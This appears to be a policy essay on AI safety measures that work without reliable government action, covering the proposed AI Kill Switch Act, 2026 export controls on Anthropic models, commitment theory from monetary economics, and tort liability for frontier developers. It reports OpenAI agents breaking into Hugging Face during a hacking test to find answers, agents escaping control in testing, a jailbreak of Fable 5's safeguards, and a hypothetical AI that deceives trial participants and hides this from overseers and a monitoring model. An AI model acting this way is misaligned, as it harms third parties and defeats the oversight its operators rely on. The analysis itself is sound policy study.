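# AI safety measures designed to work without reliable government action

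## What would it mean for an AI safety measure not to depend on the government?

AI safety measures are rules, practices and institutions meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or acting outside their operators' control. Most of those under debate in 2026 concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. Many proposals rely on a regulator, a public body that tests models, receives accident reports and can order a company to stop. These proposals work only if the regulator exists, has competent staff and acts when needed.

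Other proposals try to rely less on government action. Some give part of the work to courts, insurers, auditors, industry bodies or the companies themselves. Others use laws whose consequences take effect without anyone having to decide on them. How much each proposal still depends on the government is determined by which official acts it replaces and which it leaves in place.

### The official acts behind an ordinary rule

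A single rule can require many actions by officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Officials would have to do six things before that could happen in a real emergency.

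1. Pass a rule. Congress must enact the bill, and the department must then write detailed rules within 90 days. The bill reaches only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, where a company offers them to others, earned it at least $500 million the year before.
2. Observe the company. Developers would report incidents within 15 days, so the department would learn of most of them from the companies it supervises, and would have to notice when a report fails to arrive.
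3. Decide that the company has broken the rule. This can be hard even in the obvious case. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.
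4. Enforce. The department would consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, issue the order, and collect fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day from a company that defied an emergency order.
5. Fund the work. Somebody has to pay for people able to read the reports and test the systems. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and points out that Congress does not write statutes that let civil servants earn that much.
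6. Keep the rule in force. Later Congresses must leave the statute alone, later officials must not hollow out the rules, and courts must uphold both.

In late November 2026 the bill had not completed the first of these. It was sitting in the House Homeland Security Committee.

Because every act has to succeed, the whole chain is less likely to work than any single act in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six acts has an 80 per cent chance of happening when needed, independently of the others. All six then happen about 26 per cent of the time, and a measure that makes one of them unnecessary raises that only to about 33 per cent. In practice the acts are not independent. An administration that dislikes a rule can neglect observation, judgement and enforcement all at once, so replacing only one of those helps even less.

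Officials can choose how strictly to enforce a law even when its meaning is clear. In an October 2026 memorandum, the US Department of Justice set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its duties, which include recommending enforcement priorities and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force may also ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in an AI case. It is not yet clear how it will use these powers, but they give a handful of appointees a way to influence how often prosecutors apply a law, even if the law itself does not change.

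### Statute, agency rule, judgment and contract

The measures in this field take four legal forms, and they differ in who makes them, whom they bind and who can undo them.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, the president (or, in a state, the governor) signs or vetoes it. It binds everyone it covers, including people who objected to it, and it lasts until the legislature repeals it, it expires under its own terms, or a court strikes it down.

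Officials make agency rules using power that a statute gives them. A rule can be as binding as a statute and far more detailed, but it cannot go beyond what the statute allows. The agency must usually publish a draft and consider comments, and its later leaders can rewrite the rule by the same procedure. Agencies also issue orders to individual companies, which is quicker and requires far less public process.

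A court judgment binds the parties in a particular dispute, and the reasoning of higher courts also guides later cases. Judges cannot go looking for careless AI developers, so someone with a claim has to sue first. If the loser will not pay, the winner needs public officers to seize the money.

A contract is an exchange of promises that the law will enforce. It binds only those who agreed to it, and they can change it whenever they all consent. An outsider harmed by a breach usually has no claim under it. Companies can sign a contract without any official's permission. But when one side breaks it and refuses to make amends, the other side goes to court, so even this most private of the four forms relies on a public institution.

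### Failing to act, and acting erratically

Inaction is the more familiar of the two ways a government can be unreliable. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

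The executive branch hesitated too. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly explored a government review of such models before release. The executive order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. State legislatures have passed more, but left out some requirements. CSIS reports that drafts of both California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier developers, included a duty to use outside evaluators, which was dropped from both before they became law.

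Declining to regulate can be a considered policy, and the Trump administration defends it as one, citing competition with China. But a safety measure that requires an official to act won't work if the official doesn't act, whatever the reason.

Governments can also be unreliable by acting erratically, as happened in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic did not try to sort customers by nationality and switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which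 it understood to be a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the finding came from Amazon and that, according to the government, the jailbreak gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

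The government did not publish the order, its reason or its legal basis. Just Security, an online law forum, thought the most likely basis was an export control act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Lawyers disagreed about whether this use was legally sound. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible and the facts unclear, while an essay in the Harvard Law Review argued that a letter covering whole models, rather than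 particular outputs, fitted poorly with the export rules.

On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" and that it hoped for a "repeatable process" instead, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, after talks between Anthropic executives and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick's letter to the company said Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models. OpenAI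 released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Claims Journal reported that both companies called the moves excessive, though both had an interest in saying so. As long as the evidence stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether the June order was an overreaction. Officials' ability to move this fast also has some merit, given how long Congress takes, and Altman described the government's technical capabilities as "impressive". But there was no published standard from which the next developer could learn what a model had to pass or what would end a ban. Thomas calls the pattern "episodic, reactive government action".

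Inaction and erratic action by the government need different remedies. Private testing can continue while Congress does nothing, but it did not protect Anthropic in June, even though the company says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic still wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models, under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

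The midterm elections of November 2026 made such a statute more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong frontier AI bill early in 2027. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that Trump keeps his veto and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain.

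### Three different aims

"Not depending on the government" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The most literal aim is to need no government at all, which leaves only promises that nobody can enforce. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company can keep promises of this kind without any official acting, but no official can force it to. Its reasons to keep them are its reputation, the wishes of its customers and staff, and its own judgement of the danger. Making them enforceable would take a contract or a law, and both depend on the courts.

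A more modest aim is to need no government discretion after a law is passed. The legislature acts once and fixes the consequence in advance. For example, permission to operate a model could lapse on a set date unless an auditor has certified the model. Officials then have fewer choices to neglect or make badly, which addresses both faults described above. But the fixed consequence also applies to cases its drafters did not foresee, and somebody still has to establish that the triggering event has occurred. The approach also depends on government at the start, to pass the statute, which Congress has so far not managed to do.

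Other measures rely on a different branch or level of government, such as a court when the regulator doesn't act, or a state when Congress doesn't. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier developers, while the federal government has none. But one branch or level can still influence another. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office, and it cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Congress could go further through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Measures of this kind are the most clearly open to the relocation objection, the claim that a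 measure meant to avoid dependence on government only moves that dependence to another body or another time.

### The families of measures

Seven families of measures pursue these aims, often more than one at once.

- Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so that the prospect of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful before any regulator intervenes.
- Compulsory insurance obliges a developer to hold cover as a condition of operating, which gives an insurer with its own money at stake a motive to inspect the company and charge more for greater risk.
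- Laws that act by themselves attach a consequence to an event or a date, so that a ban, a default rule or an expiry takes effect without a fresh decision to impose it.
- Insulated agencies remain part of the government, but their founding statutes protect their leaders from dismissal or their budgets from yearly votes.
- Industry bodies write and enforce rules for their own members, usually under a public supervisor, as in the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop in 2026.
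- Private auditors examine developers in place of government inspectors, in some schemes with a licence from the state.
- Company promises and contracts bind developers through commitments they publish themselves or agreements they sign with customers, investors, governments or one another.

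## Does tying a government's hands solve the problem or only move it?

Most of these measures bind somebody in advance, so that later officials have less room to neglect or reverse a decision. Economists developed the theory behind this approach in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to explain why governments that sincerely wanted low inflation kept producing high inflation. The objection that tying a government's hands only moves the problem comes from the same debate, as do the best answers to it.

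### Why a sincere government breaks its promise

A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one for the government to announce today but will no longer be the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never pay for flood defences, nobody would build there. But people know that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the better choice. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees. The government makes a sensible decision at every step but ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

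Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it. A government that cancelled patents for this reason would get fewer inventions afterwards, so hardly anyone proposes cancelling them.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if, at each date, the policymaker does what is best given what has already happened, and later policymakers do the same. People act today partly on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, but by then those actions are fixed, so officials have no reason to consider how expectations of their choice shaped them. The consistent policy is therefore the best one only if expectations of later policy do not change what people do earlier, or if that change does not matter. This problem can arise even when officials know how the economy works, share society's aims and take the whole future into account, as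 they do in the 1977 paper.

An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose a government announces that it will halt any frontier model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that believes the announcement has a reason to spend money on safety before training the model, but a skeptical developer can train first and sign up customers. Officials would then have to choose between shutting down a product that thousands of firms use and letting it run.

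Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, measured how strong the pull is. In their model the government bears a cost *z* in each period:

*z* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The number *a* measures how much inflation hurts, and *b* measures how much the government gains when inflation is higher than expected, for instance through lower unemployment. If the government takes expectations as given, its best choice is π = *b*/*a*. But people can work this out, so they expect that rate, and the government gets inflation without the benefit of surprise, for a loss of *b*²/2*a*. A binding rule of zero inflation would reduce the loss to zero. But if people trusted the government to keep the rule, it could do better still by breaking it. Barro and Gordon call this gain, also *b*²/2*a*,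 the "temptation".

Concern for its reputation may restrain the government. In the model, people who have been cheated once expect the high inflation rate in the next period, and the government then loses *b*²/2*a*. It would gain the same amount today by breaking a promise of zero inflation, but it gives next year's loss less weight, so that promise is not credible. A promise of low but positive inflation can be credible. With invented values of *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, inflation without any promise is 2 per cent and the gain from breaking a zero-inflation promise is 4. If the government counts next year's losses at 90 per cent of their size, the threatened loss is only 3.6, and the lowest rate it can credibly promise is just over 0.1 per cent. If it counts them at 50 per cent, the lowest credible rate is about 0.7 per cent.

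This mechanism probably works less well for AI than for monetary policy. Central banks set interest rates many times a year, and anyone can look up the inflation figures. A government may face only a few decisions about truly dangerous models, outsiders may not see the test results, and after a bad enough accident there may be no later chance to punish the government.

### Delegation and McCallum's objection

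A government that cannot trust itself can give the decision to someone who does not feel the temptation. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, traces this approach to a 1985 article by the economist Kenneth Rogoff. The usual example is a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the 1990s Carl Walsh and others instead proposed a contract under which the central banker pays a penalty that rises with inflation. The penalty rate is set so that a banker acting freely picks the inflation rate the government would have liked to promise. The choice of person also seems to matter. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) collected 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 and found that inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons.

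Delegation can help outside monetary policy too. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) model tax audits by a government that can make binding promises only about the totals of its audit policy, because outsiders can't check how it divides the audit budget. They show that if the government hands the audits to a manager and bases the manager's pay on those public totals, it can do as well as a government able to commit to everything, which it can't do by running the audits itself and committing to the same totals. An AI inspectorate is in a similar position, since the public could see how many models it examined but not how thoroughly it examined each.

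Bennett McCallum thought that the contract proposal did not solve the problem, because the government that signs the contract with the central banker also has to enforce it. If the government will want more inflation after workers and firms have fixed their wages, it will also want to waive the penalty then. The temptation belongs to the government and the central bank together, so contracts between them "merely relocate it", as McCallum wrote in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). This is the original relocation objection, and it applies easily to AI. A statute can require a regulator to halt dangerous models, but if the government later wants one of those models to run, it can replace the regulator.

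In the same article, McCallum disputed the debate's starting point, that a central bank without binding commitments must give in to temptation. He argued that it can keep average inflation low and still respond to recessions, because the average rate does not depend on the size of the response. If he is right, a well-run agency could keep its word by choosing to, and some of the rules that bind it are unnecessary, though this would do little to reassure someone who distrusts the agency's next director.

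In 1997 Henrik Jensen turned the objection into a formal model, which Rotondi sets out. The government announces a penalty scheme for the central banker, people form their expectations, and then the government can change the scheme at a cost. If inflation would be π₀ without delegation, it is π₀/(1 + *k*) with delegation, where *k* grows with the weight the government puts on the cost of changing the scheme. If π₀ is 4 per cent, inflation falls to 2 per cent when *k* is 1 and to 0.4 per cent when *k* is 9, but no finite *k* brings it to zero.

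Jensen also finds that, surprisingly, when the game repeats and reputation matters, a higher cost of changing the scheme makes the ideal policy harder to sustain. The cost keeps inflation fairly low even after the government has lost people's trust, so the government has less to fear from losing it.

### What an override costs

An invented example shows what the replies to McCallum have in common. A government has promised to halt any model that fails a danger test, and has appointed a regulator to order the halt. A model then fails the test. Letting it run would be worth 10 to the officials in power, counting growth, military advantage and the developer's gratitude. They must dismiss the regulator to let it run.

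Suppose officials would gain 10 from overriding the halt but must dismiss the regulator to do it. If they lose 4 from the dismissal, through bad press and a few lost votes in Congress, they come out 6 ahead, so they dismiss the regulator and the promise fails. The developer can foresee this, so the promise gives it little reason to be careful. If the dismissal requires a new statute or a long court case, and they would lose 14 from it, they would end up 4 behind, so they leave the halt in place. The developer can foresee that too, so it has a reason to fix the model before the test.

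In both cases the government could break its promise, as McCallum said. Moving the temptation still helps in the second case, because the government would now lose more than it gained by giving in.

*Delegation of monetary policy* (Driffill and Rotondi, 2003) makes this argument for central banks. In its model, the government incurs a cost if it replaces its central banker. With suitable incentive schemes, delegation then lets some governments sustain zero inflation when they could not do so alone because they care too little about the future for reputation to restrain them. Rotondi's earlier paper adds that the cost of dismissal can be high without being prohibitive if the central banker also has a reputation to protect.

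Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that such a cost could come from the political institutions of Western democracies, which make an act of delegation costly to renegotiate. They offer the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on a treaty between states, as a credible case. Some research on veto players, the people whose consent a change requires, is consistent with this argument. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, cites two studies in which delegation strengthens commitment when veto players want different things, as a president and a Congress from opposing parties do.

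Perino's own reply is the most useful for AI, because he accepts McCallum's premise. In his model, a firm carries out a project in return for a promised payment, which the government would prefer not to make once the work is done. Writing a promise into law costs the government a certain amount, and breaking it later costs the same amount, whether the law fixes a policy or appoints an official to choose one. If the best payment is known from the start, appointing an official makes no difference, and McCallum is right.

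The result changes when the value of the project is uncertain. A fixed payment is then too generous for a poor project, but a government free to cut it would also cut it for good projects. An official who is not tempted to cheat can cut the payment only for poor projects. Commitment therefore becomes more useful, and the government is willing to spend more on it. This requires an official who shares the government's original aims and responds at least somewhat to new information.

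Legislators in 2026 cannot know which test results will signal danger in 2030. On Perino's argument, a regulator with some discretion is therefore better than a fixed list of forbidden results, as long as the regulator is hard to dismiss.

Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, rejects this line of reply. He argues that a government that chooses its contract rationally will not choose the ideal one, because that contract conflicts with what it will later want. Making the contract hard to change only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely unwilling to change it. For AI, this would mean that a legislature that expects to want exceptions would write a weak law from the start. Bilbiie still thinks his results favour real independence and a reputation built over time, rather than contracts written by the government.

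Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the cost of a change depends on its size. In Jensen's model the cost rises with the square of the change, so a tiny change has almost no cost and the government always cheats a little. In the example above the cost is the same for any change, so a large enough cost stops officials completely. Real governments can often make changes gradually. They can leave the regulator in office and narrow the definition of a dangerous model, or extend a deadline by three months and then by three more. Such changes may undermine a promise that the government would not openly override.

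### Four questions to put to every measure

The example also yields four questions, which apply to liability, insurance and private auditing as much as to regulators.

1. Who must still act? Somebody had to test the model and order the halt. A law that acts by itself removes the order but still needs a test result.
2. Can they decline? A regulator who costs 14 to dismiss is just as safe when doing nothing as when halting a model. Protection from interference does not cure inaction, and it can make inaction harder to correct.
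3. Who can undo the measure? The list has to include everyone who could do so indirectly. If dismissing the regulator costs 14 but starving the office of money costs 3, the promise is only as strong as the budget.
4. At what cost? The figure means little until one compares it with what officials would gain when the temptation comes. A cost of 14 stops a government that gains 10. It does not stop one that gains 20 because it believes that a rival country is about to release a similar model.

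The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown but would not oblige it to. The department could withdraw its own order, and the president could replace the secretary who gave it, both without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department showed in June how easily an agency can reverse itself, when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's two models 18 days after imposing them. The bill would give a willing government a power it now lacks, but it is weak on all four counts as a defence against a government that does not want to act.

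### What the theory leaves out

Time inconsistency explains why a government breaks a promise, but the US federal government has mostly not made promises about AI safety. The theory therefore explains little about a Congress that passes nothing. Kydland and Prescott also assume that everyone shares a single objective that stays the same, whereas a new administration may reverse an AI rule because it sincerely disagrees with the previous administration. A measure that prevents such a reversal lets one majority bind the next, which needs a separate justification from helping a government keep its own promises.

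Some economists doubt that the temptation matters much even in monetary policy. Bibow (2001), in *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence*, calls time inconsistency a "non-issue" in practice, and Bilbiie cites Alan Blinder's view that central bankers do not try to push output above its natural level. The temptation is more plausible for AI, since the Trump administration openly gives competition with China as a reason not to regulate. Its size in any particular case is a guess, as are the figures 10, 4 and 14.

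The models also include little about who makes an override politically difficult. Rotondi reports Adam Posen's argument that legal independence is not enough for a central bank to keep inflation low, and that the bank also needs a coalition in society willing to defend it, in practice the financial industry. Posen's evidence is disputed, but if he is right, an AI regulator would have trouble finding such a coalition, because the richest group with an interest in its decisions is the industry it would have to halt. Interest groups can also put pressure on a regulator through the legislature, as in a model by the economist Piga where they press Congress, which presses the central bank. Elected officials have sometimes tried to take delegated powers back, which the political scientist Thatcher calls "de-delegation".

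The most serious omission from the simplest models is the possibility that the rule is wrong. They assume that the promised policy is the best one, so every departure from it is a loss. Suppose the danger test in the example was faulty, the halted AI model is safe, and releasing it would be worth 12 to the public and to the officials alike. The officials will correct the mistake if they would lose 4 by dismissing the regulator, but not if they would lose 14. A barrier of 14 blocks every reversal worth less than 14 to them, including the good ones. This danger is greater in AI than in monetary policy, because the science of testing AI models is young and today's thresholds may soon look foolish. A mistaken rule may also be too lax, in which case making it hard to change protects dangerous AI models.

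Milton Friedman wanted to bind central banks more tightly than almost anyone else did, but he saw a danger in making central bankers independent. Bibow quotes his complaint that an independent Federal Reserve could be "too insulated from political pressures", as Friedman believed it had been early in the Great Depression. He also feared that policy would depend on the personalities of a few unelected officials, and that they would come to see things as bankers do. He proposed a fixed growth rate for the money supply, which would leave them nothing to decide. John Maynard Keynes, by Bibow's account, preferred to divide the work. Parliament would pass the basic currency laws, the government would set the aims of policy, and the central bank's experts would choose the means, exposed to outside criticism. Applied to AI, Keynes's scheme would have elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable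 and the regulator judge whether a given model exceeds it.

Later work considers more flexible rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can specify in advance different responses to different events. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet model a government whose control passes between rival factions. When a legislature delegates to the executive in their model, the best arrangement leaves the executive free to respond to moderate shocks but sets a cap and a floor for extreme ones. In an alternative arrangement, the executive may go outside those limits if the other faction agrees. An AI law on this pattern might let a regulator adjust its tests freely but require both parties' consent to release a model that had failed the most serious tests.

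Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider a decision-maker who knows more than the person setting the limits but tends to go too far. If the cost of checking the facts is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The decision-maker acts freely below the threshold but must ask for a check to go beyond it. In the example, the government could lift a halt without dismissing anyone if an outside panel confirmed that the model was safe. If the panel's review costs 2, lifting the mistaken halt brings a net gain of 10, while overriding a sound one still brings a loss of 14. These figures hold only if the panel is competent and honest, and a government eager to release the model has a reason to pick members who will approve it.

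## Can lawsuits make AI developers careful when regulators do nothing?

People can sue AI developers without waiting for a regulator to act. The threat of having to pay damages can make a developer careful even if no case reaches a judge.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that the threat of lawsuits should be the main tool for controlling frontier AI. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil compares AI with climate change. Economists can estimate the damage a ton of carbon dioxide does, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter, so a tax suits the problem better than lawsuits. With AI, he expects that it will be hard to estimate in advance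 how much risk a developer's decision adds, but that people can often trace harm, once it has happened, to the company that built or ran the system.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The usual basis for such a claim is negligence. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care and failed to take that care. They must also show that this failure caused them a kind of loss the law compensates, in a way the developer could have foreseen.

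The failure of care is usually the hardest part to prove. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, and which is still common, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better isolation for a test of hacking skills costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million break-in from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The isolation prevents $15 million of expected harm, so a developer that omits it is negligent. But the plaintiff has to convince a court of those percentages, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

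The plaintiff also has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Under current American law, declining to build the system does not count as one. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe, so a developer could follow the best practice in its industry and still cause enormous harm without owing damages.

### What strict liability would change

Under strict liability, people and companies must pay for harm they cause even if they were not careless. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the AI system caused the harm, but not that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

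Strict liability would also make the developer pay for harm that reasonable precautions don't prevent. In the example, a developer that buys the better isolation still runs a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million break-in, an expected harm of $5 million. Victims bear that loss under negligence, but strict liability shifts it to the developer, which then has a reason to try to invent new safety methods and to cancel a test that is worth less than $5 million to it. Weil considers this the main advantage of strict liability, because a negligence rule requires only established practices.

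Van der Merwe and his colleagues worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. A developer would pay for all the harm its AI system does but collect only part of the benefit, since people gain from new medicines or software without paying the company that made them possible. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes for useful work, and points out that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the scheme depend on Congress setting the subsidies well.

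American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that are dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants them to add advanced AI. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, compares frontier developers to people who keep wild animals, who must pay if an animal hurts someone even if they built a good cage. State judges could make this change without a new statute, but they would have to decide whether training AI models is unusual enough to qualify. And because the doctrine covers physical harm, it may not apply to data theft.

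### When the harm is too large to pay for

Strict liability still deters too little if the developer cannot pay the damages. A developer worth $100 billion might run a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, and the other $9 billion of expected harm does not deter it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it may owe.

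Suppose a safety measure costs $3 billion a year and would halve the risk. It would spare the public $5 billion of expected harm each year but save the developer only $500 million. A developer that cared only about money would turn it down. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover $1 trillion either.

Weil proposes to collect the money before the catastrophe. Sometimes an AI system causes a modest accident in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse. The court would then award punitive damages, which are money beyond the victims' loss, to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked. In the case he works through, the total is:

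*D* = *q* × *H*

Here *q* is the chance that deploying the system would cause an uninsurable catastrophe, and *H* is the average harm such a catastrophe would do.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The punitive damages are therefore $2 billion, and each participant receives $20 million on top of the $100,000. Weil argues that the people who deployed the system could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. If it had had larger goals, it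 might have hidden its behaviour until it could do more damage.

This sum is still too small if such accidents are rare, because the developer weighs the cost before it knows whether an accident will happen. If deploying the system has only a 10 per cent chance of leading to such a judgment, the expected punitive damages are $200 million, not $2 billion. A court could correct this by dividing the award by the chance of a judgment, but only up to the amount the developer can pay. The developer worth $100 billion faces $9 billion a year too little in expected liability. Awards of $30 billion would close that gap if smaller accidents led to a judgment in 30 per cent of years, but at 3 per cent the award would have to be $300 billion, three times what the developer is worth.

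Existing law is also an obstacle to the proposal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. They also hesitate when the punitive award is many times the compensation, and in the drug trial it is 200 times. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution would rarely permit a ratio far above nine to one. The Court was more lenient in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where it upheld an award of $10 million on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, as Weil notes, but they could not remove a constitutional limit on the ratio.

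### Can a jury price a near miss?

The size of the award depends heavily on the 0.2 per cent risk estimate in the drug trial. If the jury had said 0.02 per cent, the award would have been $200 million, and at 2 per cent it would have been $20 billion. Weil accepts that such risks are very hard to estimate and has urged AI safety researchers to work on the problem. But he argues that regulators face it too, since they cannot tell how strict to be without some view of the danger, and that a jury at least decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

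Weil is right that a jury has better evidence, but a jury has to name a figure. A regulator can often manage with a rough ranking, for instance by requiring strong isolation for any AI model that is good at hacking. Errors in the jury's figure matter less if overestimates and underestimates cancel out, because a developer plans around the average award. But they may not cancel out, since jurors who have just heard from injured people might guess high, and a rich defendant can hire better experts to argue the figure down.

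Developers could also respond to the threat by preventing small accidents without making large ones less likely. In the drug trial, the company might train its system not to lie to patients without reducing the system's wider tendency to deceive its overseers. Weil concedes that this could happen but sees no strong reason to expect it. He would also set higher punitive damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would have done more to reduce the larger risk. A company that had neglected research into deception would then pay more than one that had missed a flaw specific to drug trials.

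Concealment seems a more serious danger. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how easily a developer might escape notice. The platform's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose AI model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI had expected to owe billions of dollars in damages, it would have had a strong reason to say nothing. Weil's proposal would therefore work better alongside a duty to report accidents, with heavy penalties for hiding them, which would require a statute and someone to enforce it.

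The last objection is that some catastrophes would leave no courts, or no people to sue. Weil designed the early charge for this case, but it fails if no smaller accident comes first. He admits this too, but again doubts it is likely. There have been many incidents so far. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But the AI systems best at deception would probably give the fewest warnings, and they may also be the most dangerous.

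### Who could sue over the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI would be an unusually easy defendant to sue. As Weil points out, it identified itself, described in a blog post how it had weakened the models' safeguards, and has the money to pay. The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, and they apparently broke in to find the answers.

Hugging Face, as the victim, has the most obvious claim. If an OpenAI employee had done the same thing to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and supervised that person carefully, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. In Weil's example, a nightclub must pay if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents were working on the task OpenAI had set, so they resemble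 the bouncer working the door. But the rule does not apply to them, because an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person.

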